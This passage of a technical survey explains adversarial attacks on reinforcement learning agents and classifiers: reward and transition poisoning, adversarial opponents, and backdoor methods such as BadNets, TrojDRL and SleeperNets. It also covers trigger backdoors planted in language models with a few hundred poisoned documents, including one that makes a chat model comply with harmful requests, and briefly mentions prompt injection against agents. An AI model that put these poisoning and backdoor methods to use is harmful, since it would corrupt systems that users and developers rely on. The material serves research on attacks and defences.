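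No defence is best on all four robots. On Walker2d, the simple penalty gives the best result. On Hopper, ordinary SAC is already robust, so there is little to improve. The new methods help most on HalfCheetah and Ant. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS lowers the score without an attack by 45%, a much larger drop than robust image classifiers usually show in accuracy. On Ant, the new methods lower the score without an attack little or not at all, but the results under attack vary widely. VALT-SOFT's score of 2,757 under attack has a standard deviation of 1,297 over twenty episodes.

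An older combination, PPO with the penalty, reached a worst score of 3,196 on Ant, higher than any SAC agent's, but it needed 10 million training steps, compared with 3 million for the SAC agents. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS was more robust after 1 million steps (4,647) than PPO trained in turns with an attacker was after 10 million (3,504).

The worst scores in these tables are upper limits on the true worst case, like a classifier's measured accuracy under attack. A learned attacker is optimal in theory, but its training may stop short of the best attack. On HalfCheetah, the learned attackers reduced the VALT-EPS agent's score only to between 5,216 and 5,707, while a gradient attack that minimised the agent's own estimate of its action value reduced it to 4,647. That estimate already includes long-term consequences, so the gradient attack benefits from what the agent learned about them during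 training.

### Opponents that change the true state

In all these attacks, the agent sees something false. With an adversarial policy, the attacker instead controls another player in the same environment and has no access to the agent's inputs. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the approach in *Adversarial Policies* (2020). The opponent makes legal moves, and the agent sees the results correctly, but the moves lead the agent into situations it handles badly. In one game between simulated humanoids, an opponent that was supposed to block a runner learned to win by lying on the ground in strange positions, which made the runner fall over without being touched.

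An attacker who acts through an opponent can make only legal moves, but no $\varepsilon$ limits how unusual the resulting state may look. Zhang and colleagues point out that this attack is in one respect easier to defend against than falsified observations. An agent facing a fixed opponent that changes the true state still has an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal stationary policy, whereas a fixed attacker who falsifies observations makes the problem partially observable.

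Agents have remained vulnerable to adversarial policies even in games they play far better than people do. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that would lose to ordinary amateurs but beat the strong Go program KataGo in most games. The opponent got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group, and KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested several defences, including repeated training against such opponents. The defences helped against the known attack, but newly trained opponents could still win.

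An attacker can similarly inject text into what a language-model agent observes by hiding instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. The model's parameters stay the same, but the agent may follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

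## Changing the rewards an agent learns from

Unlike false observations, false rewards harm an agent only while it is still learning. Many agents learn from rewards that outsiders can influence. A recommender system, for example, may count clicks as rewards, and an attacker can fake clicks or block real ones. (Poisoned human preferences and agents that alter their own reward are separate problems.)

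In reward poisoning, the environment produces a reward $r_t$ at step $t$, the attacker adds $\delta_t$, and the agent receives $r_t + \delta_t$. The attacker's budget usually limits each change to $|\delta_t| \le \Delta$. The attacker typically wants the agent to learn a target policy.

### The attack on Q-learning

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* analyses this attack on an agent that keeps a table of estimated action values. After each move, the agent updates one entry:

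$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\Big(r_t + \delta_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\Big),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it picks one at random. The attacker knows the environment and sees the agent's table before choosing $\delta_t$. The attack counts as feasible if the expected number of steps at which the table disagrees with the target policy is finite, however long the agent goes on learning.

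The paper's running example lengthens the chain from the beginning of this report to four ordinary states in a row, with a goal at the right end. The attacker wants the agent to go left in the leftmost state, where it hits a wall and stays put, and to go right everywhere else.

The published thresholds for this chain match a version in which the last move also costs 0.1, so reaching the goal gives a net reward of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right is worth 0.9 in the state next to the goal, and 0.71, 0.539 and 0.385 in the states further left. Going left in the leftmost state and acting optimally afterwards is worth $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.385 = 0.247$. The attacker has to overcome the gap between going right and going left in that state, about 0.139.

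### The action gap as a margin

Let $g$ be the largest amount by which the best action beats the attacker's preferred action in any state. The paper derives two thresholds from $g$.

The lower threshold comes from asking how far an attacker can move the estimates at all. Adding $\Delta$ to every reward for ever raises each action value by $\Delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$, and subtracting it lowers each value by the same amount. No sequence of smaller changes can do more, so every estimate eventually stays within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of its true value. In the worst case, the best action looks worse by that amount and the attacker's action looks better by it. The best action still leads if $g > 2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the attack must fail when

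$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}.$$

This guarantees only that the attacker can't impose the whole target policy. If $\Delta$ is also below the threshold computed from the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, the agent learns the correct policy.

For the upper threshold, the paper constructs an attack that works. In each state where the attacker has a preference, it raises the value of the target action by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ and lowers the values of the other actions by the same amount. The order reverses if $2\Delta/(1+\gamma) > g$. The attacker then works backwards through the Bellman equation to find rewards that produce these values. A reward is the difference between an action's value and $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. Each of those two values has changed by at most $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$, so the reward changes by at most $(1+\gamma)\Delta/(1+\gamma)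 = \Delta$, which the budget allows. The attack can therefore succeed when

$$\Delta > \frac{(1+\gamma)\,g}{2}.$$

In the chain, the thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132. Both results hold only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

A larger gap forces the attacker to make larger changes, as a larger margin does for a classifier. For a linear classifier, however, a single threshold separates the perturbations that can change the label from those that can't. Here there are two thresholds, and the gap alone doesn't determine whether an attack between them can succeed. The thresholds differ by a factor of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 199 for 0.99, so the undetermined range widens as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

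The paper therefore recommends designing rewards so that good and bad actions have very different values. This helps only if the limit on the attacker's changes to the rewards stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes every gap ten times larger, but if the attacker can change each reward by a fixed percentage, the possible changes also become ten times larger.

### An example with two actions

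A minimal example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the better action is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Taking the other action once and the better one afterwards is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.6$. The gap is 0.4, so an attacker provably fails if the limit per step is below $0.1 \times 0.4/2 = 0.02$ and provably can succeed if it is above $1.9 \times 0.4/2 = 0.38$.

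A much smaller attack also works. If the attacker lowers the reward of 1 by 0.21 and raises the reward of 0.6 by 0.21, the agent receives 0.79 and 0.81. The values become 8.08 and 8.10, and the agent learns to prefer the worse action. Reaching the upper threshold is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the attack to succeed.

No fixed change below 0.2 can reverse the choice, because the two rewards would stay in their original order. The theorems don't settle whether an attacker with a limit between 0.02 and 0.2 could do better by varying the changes over time.

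### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack always makes the same change to the reward for a given action in a given state, so the agent learns as if it were in an ordinary environment with different rewards. An adaptive attack also depends on what the agent has learned so far, and can succeed far more quickly.

The chain shows why the time a fixed attack needs can grow exponentially with the number of states. Under the target policy, the agent goes right everywhere except in the leftmost state, so it moves away from the one state where it still has something to learn. If it acts at random 10% of the time, it moves left on only 5% of its steps. It needs several left moves close together to reach the wall, and each additional state multiplies the expected wait by about $0.95/0.05 = 19$.

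An adaptive attacker first teaches the agent to go left, contrary to the final target, so that it reaches the wall quickly. There the attacker teaches it to keep pushing left, and then teaches it to go right in the other states. At each step, the attacker makes the smallest change that puts the current action above or below the other actions in the agent's table. For example, with a step size of 0.9, the attacker must add 0.3 to the reward to raise an estimate by 0.27.

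When there are several target states, the attacker starts with the one farthest from where the agent begins. The agent then doesn't have to pass through states where it has already learned the attacker's chosen action, which might lead it away from the next target. The paper proves that this attack takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, provided that there are few target states. For each target state, the bound contains a factor equal to the number of actions divided by the exploration probability, which is 20 with two actions and 10% exploration.

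The table shows how often the agent's policy differed from the target in the first 100,000 steps on the chain.

| Attack | Limit on each change | Steps off target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack from the proof | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive attack designed by hand | 1 | 30 |
| Adaptive attack refined by reinforcement learning | 1 | 13 |

The adaptive attacks had a larger limit here, which they need because they must change a ranking in a single update. With a limit of 0.1, they did no better than fixed attacks. Both kinds still kept the agent on the target policy most of the time, although 0.1 is below the upper threshold of 0.132. These runs used a constant step size, which the theorems don't cover, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it exactly.

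A separate comparison used chains of 3 to 12 states and a limit of 2 for every attack. The time needed grew with the number of states, roughly exponentially for the best fixed attack and linearly for the adaptive ones.

An attacker trained from scratch with reinforcement learning never imposed all the target actions in any of four tests, probably because it seldom came across some of the target states. Starting training from the hand-designed attack solved this. On one 10 by 10 grid, the refined attack took about 500 steps, half as many as the hand-designed one.

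### What a lasting attack costs

Limiting the size of each change does not determine how much an attacker changes in total. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, consider this total for agents that maximise their average reward. They begin with an agent that receives the whole poisoned reward function and computes the best policy for it.

The attacker looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policy beat every other policy by a chosen margin. A solution always exists, because the attacker can lower the rewards of unwanted actions as far as necessary. With 100 states and two actions, there are about $10^{30}$ other policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker has to check only the 100 that differ from the target in a single state. The conditions are linear in the rewards, so standard convex optimisation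 solves the problem, in less than a second for 100 states. The label-flipping problem for classifiers, by contrast, is NP-hard.

When an agent learns by acting, the attacker has to falsify its rewards step after step, so the total change keeps growing. In the two-action example, an attacker who shifts both rewards by 0.21 adds 0.21 to the total at every step, indefinitely. The attacker could instead leave the reward of 0.6 alone and lower the other from 1 to 0.59. This change is larger, at 0.41, but is needed only when the agent tries the better action. If the agent does so 100 times in 10,000 steps, the total is 41, compared with 2,100 for the other attack.

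This works against any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss, compared with always following the best policy, falls towards zero. Such a learner takes actions that look bad less and less often, so the average amount by which the attacker changes the rewards also falls towards zero. Rakhsha and colleagues confirmed this in an environment with four states. Attacks that left the rewards of the target actions unchanged needed smaller changes per step over time, while the others kept needing about the same amount. The attacker had to know the environment but not the agent's algorithm.

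An agent that learns efficiently stops taking the actions that the attacker has to penalise, so the attacker needs to change few rewards. An attacker poisoning a classifier doesn't have this advantage, because the classifier doesn't choose which examples it sees and the number of false examples needed depends on the training set.

### Tasks that resist cheap attacks

If an agent keeps its reward estimates in a table, an attacker can change the reward of one action without affecting any other. Agents in large environments instead estimate rewards from features, so what they learn about one action also changes what they expect from others. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that this can make some target policies impossible to impose with only a little tampering.

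They study linear MDPs, in which the expected reward at each step of an episode is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a known list of $d$ features of a state and action, and $\theta$ is a list of weights. They call a task attackable if, for any no-regret learner, an attack can make the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

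To decide this, one looks for false weights $\theta^\dagger$ that give the target action $\pi^\dagger(s)$ the largest possible lead $\epsilon$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\quad & \epsilon\\
\text{subject to}\quad & Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for all } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s),\\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta,\\
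& \|\theta^\dagger\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality on action values makes the target action better than every alternative under the false rewards. It applies only in states that the target policy visits, because an agent following that policy reaches no others. The equality keeps the reward of the target action at its true value in those states, so the attacker changes no rewards when the agent follows the target policy. The limit on the size of $\theta^\dagger$ keeps the false rewards within the range that the model allows. Each step of an episode has its own weights and its own copy of these constraints. The problem is a convex program, which standard software can solve.

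Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the task is attackable if and only if the best $\epsilon$ is positive, and is intrinsically robust otherwise. Attacking a robust task successfully requires an amount of tampering proportional to the number of episodes, even against an ordinary learning algorithm with no defence.

For example, suppose a robot chooses between speeds of 1, 2 and 3, and its reward is 0.2 times its speed. The robot knows that the rewards lie on a straight line but not which line. An attacker who wants the robot to choose speed 2 has to keep the reward for that speed at 0.4. But any straight line through that point is at least as high at speed 1 or at speed 3, so speed 2 can never be strictly the best. The largest possible $\epsilon$ is therefore 0, and the task is intrinsically robust.

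An attacker who wants the agent to choose speed 1 doesn't have this problem. A line that falls from 0.2 at speed 1 to 0 at speed 3 makes speed 1 the best choice by 0.1. Robustness therefore depends on the target policy as well as the task. An attacker who only wants to do damage can look for a harmful target policy that is attackable.

This is consistent with Rakhsha and colleagues' finding that reward poisoning always succeeds, because their attacker can change each reward separately and by any amount.

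Few realistic tasks are exactly linear, so to test the theory on simulated control tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find features in which each task is approximately linear, then solved the convex program with those features. The attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. For each task, the researchers collected 100 learned versions that the program classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust, and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes.

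| Task | Attackable: cost levelled off | Attackable: agent learned the target | Robust: cost kept rising | Robust: agent did not learn the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were mostly right, but the mistakes were concentrated among the versions classed as robust, where they matter most to a defender. Between 7% and 12% of those versions did not stop the agent from learning the attacker's policy.

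A deeper problem with the linear assumption is that training the features involves chance, so the same task came out as attackable in some runs and robust in others. Each result therefore applies to one learned description of the task, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that it may guarantee nothing about the original environment.

The exact result also assumes that the attacker knows the environment. An attacker who doesn't can use a two-stage attack, first making the target policy look best while collecting data, then using that data to penalise the other actions. If several conditions hold, the cost grows with the number of episodes $T$ roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Another attack might still succeed on a task that this method classifies as not attackable.

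### Attacks on deep agents

When an agent learns with a neural network instead of a table, an attacker can rarely compute the best attack. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) assumes an attacker who knows neither the environment's dynamics nor the agent's algorithm and has little memory or computing power. The attacker could corrupt only 0.5% to 20% of the training steps.

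Corrupting rewards at random steps usually achieves little for the attacker. If every episode has 200 steps and the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward at 5% of them, every policy loses about ten times that amount per episode. The ranking of policies stays the same, so the agent still learns the best one.

Xu and colleagues tested two attacks that depend on the agent's action. In the first, the attacker picks an arbitrary action for each state and penalises the agent whenever it takes that action or one close to it. This is likely to block a necessary turn in a maze with a single route to the exit, but in an open space the agent can take another route. The second attack suits open spaces better. The attacker penalises every action except a randomly chosen one, so the agent learns to wander aimlessly. Under both attacks, the agent soon avoids the penalised actions, so the attacker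 has to change few rewards.

The experiments covered six learning algorithms and eight simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and controlling walking robots. In most cases, both attacks made the agent learn a much worse policy, while random corruption had little effect. The stronger attack varied by task and algorithm. Penalising a chosen action worked much better on the HalfCheetah robot with one algorithm, while the wandering attack worked better on MountainCar with another. Both failed in a few cases, such as LunarLander with one type of DQN.

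Xu and colleagues measured harm conservatively, by recording the best policy the agent found at any time during training. However, the individual changes to the reward were large. Each exceeded the average difference in reward per step between the best and worst policies, though the total change in one episode had to stay below the difference between those policies' scores.

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) presents a different way to choose when to attack. The attack targets agents that collect a batch of experience, update their policy from it and then discard it. The attacker intercepts each batch and can change the recorded rewards, states or actions before the update.

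The attacker keeps a copy of the agent's policy, or an imitation of it if the parameters are secret. For each batch, it computes the most harmful permitted change and predicts how much that change would alter the next policy. It uses the budget only on updates where the predicted effect is large compared with earlier ones. To judge what is harmful, the attacker also learns the true value of the agent's situation from the unpoisoned data, which the agent no longer sees.

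In tests with four algorithms and five simulated tasks, this attack lowered the agents' rewards more than poisoning random updates in almost every case. Randomly chosen changes sometimes helped the agent. A false reward that pushes the agent towards a poor immediate outcome may lead it to a better part of the environment, so an attacker has to consider where the agent will go next. In CartPole and LunarLander, Sun and colleagues also made agents learn to keep moving right.

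The budgets in these two sets of experiments are not comparable because Xu and colleagues count individual steps, whereas Sun and colleagues count poisoned updates, each of which can involve many steps. Sun and colleagues' attacker also needs more access, since the attack works only if the agent waits for a complete batch that the attacker can edit. Xu and colleagues adapted their attack to this setting and report that it did more damage with less computation.

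### Poisoned transitions and other routes

An attacker can also change which state follows the agent's action, without changing the rewards. In an inventory system, for example, the next state depends on supply and demand, which an outsider may be able to influence.

Suppose the two-action example gets an additional bad state, in which the agent earns nothing for one step before it returns. The attacker wants the agent to choose the action that pays 0.6, and sends it to the bad state with probability $q$ whenever it takes the other action. Always choosing the target action is worth $0.6/0.1 = 6$, and being in the bad state is worth $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$. A single switch to the action that pays 1 is then worth

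$$1 + 0.9\,\big[(1-q)\times 6 + q \times 5.4\big] = 6.4 - 0.54\,q.$$

This falls below 6 when $q$ exceeds about 0.74, so the attacker has to divert roughly three out of four attempts. If the bad state gives a reward of 0.3 instead of 0, even diverting every attempt lowers the value only to 6.13, so the attack is impossible with any budget.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove more generally that poisoning transitions can be infeasible, for example when all rewards are nearly the same. It can succeed if some state is bad enough to outweigh the advantage of the unwanted action, and the attack they construct diverts the agent to the worst available state. In their four-state environment, reward poisoning could always give the target policy the required lead, but transition poisoning could not if the lead had to exceed 0.85. Transition poisoning is also harder to compute. With 100 states, an approximate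 solution took 157 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for reward poisoning. The computation becomes much easier if the attacker leaves the transitions of the target actions unchanged, which an attack on a learning agent requires anyway.

An attacker who controls both rewards and transitions can change both at once. In the example with a bad state that gives no reward, diverting half of the attempts at the unwanted action lowers its value by 0.27, and a penalty slightly above 0.13 is then enough to make the agent avoid it. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, analyze such joint attacks and find that they require less manipulation than either type alone. They also cover agents that discount future rewards, such as those that use Q-learning.

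An attacker who can't change the reward values may still be able to delay the rewards, so that the agent credits them to the wrong actions. An attacker can also act through an opponent in the same environment, as with adversarial policies, but while the agent is still learning.

### Defences and their guarantees

A defender who suspects poisoning can consider which true rewards the attacker might have altered to produce the ones the agent received. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policy outperform all others by a certain margin. The defender then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance over all true rewards consistent with that assumption.

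In the two-action example, an attacker who wants a lead of 0.02 changes each reward by 0.21, so the agent sees 0.79 and 0.81. Such an attack would produce exactly this lead, so the true rewards could be $0.79 + x$ and $0.81 - x$ for any $x \ge 0$. An agent that favours the second action could lose a lot if $x$ is large, and one that favours the first earns less than 0.8 on average if $x$ is 0. Choosing by coin toss earns 0.8 on average for every possible $x$, so it has the best worst case. This is less than the 1 the agent could earn without an attack, but more than the 0.6 it would earn by choosing the action that appears better.

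Banihashem and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true reward that the defended policy earns, and an upper limit on how much worse it can be than the attacker's target policy. These guarantees depend on what the defender assumes about the attack. If the attacker aims for a lead of 0.1, the agent sees rewards of 0.75 and 0.85. A defender who expects a lead of 0.02 concludes that nobody has tampered with the rewards, so it trusts them and earns 0.6. Banihashem and colleagues also derive policies for a defender who doesn't know the lead.

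Corruption-robust learning assumes a limit on the total corruption but nothing about the attacker's goal. The algorithms typically guarantee that the agent's total loss, compared with the best policy, is at most the usual bound without corruption plus a term that grows with the total corruption. The main idea is to keep trying an action until corruption within the limit could not explain its poor results.

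In the two-action example, an attacker who changes the rewards by a total of 41 makes an ordinary learner try the better action only 100 times in 10,000 steps. The learner loses 0.4 on each of the other 9,900 steps, or 3,960 in total. A robust learner can reduce this loss if it is given 41 as an upper limit on the total corruption. It tries both actions equally often and rejects one only when the difference between their average rewards is too large for the attacker to have caused.

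After $m$ tries of each action, an attacker with a budget of 41 can shift the difference between their average rewards by at most $41/m$. The true difference is 0.4, so the agent observes a difference of at least $0.4 - 41/m$ in favour of the better action. The agent can be certain which action is better once the observed difference exceeds $41/m$, which is guaranteed after 206 tries of each. By then it has lost about 82 in reward by trying the worse action, roughly twice the attacker's budget. With noisy rewards it would need more tries.

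The guarantee is of little use against an attacker who can keep corrupting rewards. At 0.21 of corruption per step, the total corruption grows in proportion to the number of steps, and so does the loss the guarantee allows. The defence is similar to a vote among classifiers, which also tolerates only a limited amount of poisoned data.

Xu and colleagues point out that such guarantees exist mainly for problems with a single state or a finite table, and don't extend to deep reinforcement learning. They mention one algorithm with a guarantee for a simplified version of the deep setting, where action values are linear and the number of actions is finite. Its developers also tested it on deep agents, but only against an attack that flips the rewards. Xu and colleagues found that attack inefficient, so the test may have made the algorithm look safer than it is.

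## Attacks that involve both training and test time

A backdoor attack requires a change at both training and test time, so it doesn't fit the division between poisoning and evasion. During training, the attacker trains the model to give a wrong output when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker. The finished model behaves normally unless the trigger appears in its input.

### Backdoors in classifiers

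Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, consider a user who pays someone else to train a neural network, or who downloads a finished one. The user chooses the architecture, tests the network on private validation data and rejects it if its accuracy is below some target $a^*$. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the label that the network gives to $x$, and let $\tau(x)$ be the same input with the trigger added. A targeted attacker then wants parameters that satisfy two conditions:

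$$\text{accuracy}(h_\theta;\, D_{\text{val}}) \ge a^* \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_\theta(\tau(x)) = y_{\text{attack}}.$$

The classifier from the beginning of this report, with the score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, shows why these conditions are compatible. Suppose it has a third input $t$, the brightness of a corner pixel that is black in every ordinary image, and the attacker gives this input a weight of $-12$:

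$$3x_1 + 4x_2 - 12t - 5.$$

Every ordinary input has $t = 0$, so the third weight doesn't affect its score or the test accuracy. With $t = 1$, the input $(2,1)$ scores $-7$ instead of 5 and gets the wrong label. A user can't find this error with ordinary test images, and can't add the trigger to them without knowing what it is.

Clean training data doesn't correct the weight either, because the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is proportional to its input, which is zero in every clean example.

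In the attack by Gu and colleagues, the attacker plants the backdoor by poisoning the training set. In their test on MNIST digits, the attacker copied some training images, added a trigger (one bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner), and gave the copies false labels. In one version the false label was the next digit, so a 3 with the trigger was labeled 4. The resulting network misclassified 0.48% of clean test images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data. It gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of images with the trigger. The attack worked when images with the trigger made up 10% of the training set, a far larger share than later attacks need.

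They also tested a detector of US traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network labelled 90% to 94% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed limit signs, depending on the picture on the sticker. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified their photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

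A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger in advance and can reuse it on any stop sign without further access to the model, whereas most evasion attackers have to compute a new perturbation for each input. The trigger may also change a few pixels completely, and a certificate that covers only slight changes to each pixel does not protect against this.

Retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of the backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network derived from a US model without the backdoor was 72.7% and 70.2% accurate, respectively. The backdoor no longer produced one chosen label, but it still caused errors.

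The attacker can strengthen this effect before releasing the US network by increasing the input weights of neurons that respond only to the trigger. Multiplying these weights by 20 lowered the Swedish network's accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%. It also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%, a drop that a careful user might notice.

### The number of poisoned documents in language models

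Language models learn from text on the public web, some of which attackers can edit. Earlier research on poisoning this text assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether that percentage determines an attack's success.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

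With 250 documents, the attack worked on every model size. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. Text was noticeably garbled at an increase of 50, and the trigger caused increases of more than 200. With 100 documents, they saw no successful attack.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, a figure from earlier work, they would have to place about 7,000 such documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. Stating the attacker's budget as a percentage therefore makes large models look much harder to attack than they were in this experiment.

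The classifier with the extra input suggests a reason. Suppose training processes one example at a time with the logistic loss and a step size of 0.1, and the third weight starts at zero. Each poisoned example is the input $(2,1)$ with $t = 1$ and the wrong label. If the clean examples keep the other weights fixed, about 60 poisoned examples lower the third weight past $-5$, where the predicted label flips. Clean examples don't change the third weight, so the number is the same with a thousand of them or a billion.

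A language model has no weight reserved for the trigger, so clean text can interfere with what it has learned about the trigger. In further experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen rather than on that share.

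The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed roughly constant when they fine-tuned a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same training batch, perhaps because fewer training steps then included poisoned data.

The percentage of poisoned data remains a useful measure for other kinds of poisoning. In Fowl and colleagues' attack on overall accuracy, making 10% of the images clean undid most of the damage. Clean images affect the same predictions that this attack targets, whereas a backdoor changes predictions on inputs that clean data rarely or never contains. It is therefore more natural to limit a backdoor attack by the number of poisoned examples, as in Deep Partition Aggregation's certificates.

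The pretraining experiments covered only two simple behaviours, producing gibberish and switching language, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. More complex behaviours might need more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, so the 250 documents that were enough to plant one may not be enough to compromise a released product.

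### Planting a backdoor in an agent

An attacker can give a classifier wrong training labels, but a reinforcement learning agent has no labels, so the attacker has to make the wrong action look rewarding. In *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), the attacker adds a 3 by 3 patch of pixels to the corner of the game screen at selected training steps, then reports a reward of $+1$ if the agent takes the target action and $-1$ otherwise.

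In a stronger version, the attacker also forces the agent to take the target action at half of these steps. In an untargeted version, the attacker forces random actions and rewards all of them, so that the agent learns to act at random when it sees the patch.

Targeted attacks on six Atari games worked with the patch in as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. When the patch was present, the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time. The table gives the average number of states before an agent lost a life in Breakout, a game in which the player uses a paddle to keep a ball in the air.

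| Agent | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 613 | 723 |
| Targeted attack, actions forced in training | 660 | 24 |
| Targeted attack, only observations and rewards altered | 621 | 26 |
| Untargeted attack | 741 | 20 |

About 20 states pass between two hits of the ball, so the agents with a backdoor usually missed the next ball. Without the patch, they survived about as long as the normal agent, given how widely individual results varied. The patch didn't harm the normal agent, so the attack didn't simply exploit an existing sensitivity to strange pixels.

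Defences designed for classifiers worked poorly on reinforcement learning agents. One method groups training inputs by the network's internal responses and looks for a separate group containing the trigger. It failed because there were so few poisoned states and because more than one kind of ordinary situation led the agent to choose the target action. Another method, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs possible triggers from the trained network. It found a patch close to the real trigger after a targeted attack, but not after an untargeted attack, which doesn't link the trigger to a single action.

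A backdoor is also harder to remove from an agent than from a classifier. A classifier's owner can retrain it on correctly labeled examples, but an agent's owner has no list of correct actions and would have to retrain the agent in an environment that may contain poisoned states.

### Rewards that fit the task

Fixed rewards of $+1$ and $-1$ don't always work, because an agent also considers the rewards that follow its action. Suppose the target action ends an episode with no reward, while the alternative leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the alternative is worth $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$. If the attacker adds the trigger to the first state, the fixed rewards make the target action worth 1 and the alternative $-1 + 9 = 8$, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger.

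*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that in some tasks, attacks that use fixed rewards fail regardless of the size of the rewards or how many steps the attacker poisons. Large rewards can also disrupt the agent's normal behaviour. In one example, the agent learns to take a longer route because it collects more of the attacker's rewards on the way.

The SleeperNets attack instead cancels the future. When the agent takes action $a$ in a state with the trigger and reaches $s'$, the attacker reports the reward

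$$\mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s'),$$

where $a^+$ is the target action, the first term is 1 if the agent took it and 0 otherwise, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state under the agent's current policy. The agent adds $\gamma V(s')$ when it evaluates the action, so the two future terms cancel. The target action is then worth exactly 1 and every other action 0, whatever the consequences in the real task.

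The attacker also adjusts the reward for the step before the trigger appears, so that arriving in a state with the trigger is worth as much as arriving in the same state without it. The best policy for clean states is therefore the same as without the attack. These guarantees hold if the trigger never occurs naturally and the agent finds the best policy for the poisoned data.

The attacker estimates $V(s')$ by waiting until an episode ends and adding up the recorded rewards before the agent learns from them. In six tasks, including Atari games, simulated driving and Bitcoin trading, the agents always took the target action when they saw the trigger. Their normal returns were at least 96.5% of those of unpoisoned agents.

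The attacker can stop poisoning whenever the backdoor works perfectly and resume when it weakens. This lowered the share of poisoned observations to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading. In a task where a car merges onto a highway, the attack had a success rate above 95% with a poisoning budget of 0.25%.

A defender can detect such rewards if they are far outside the task's normal range. In the example above, the attacker has to report $0 - 0.9 \times 10 = -9$ for the alternative action, although real rewards are between 0 and 1. Many learning algorithms also clip rewards to a fixed range, which would turn the $-9$ into 0 and make the alternative attractive again.

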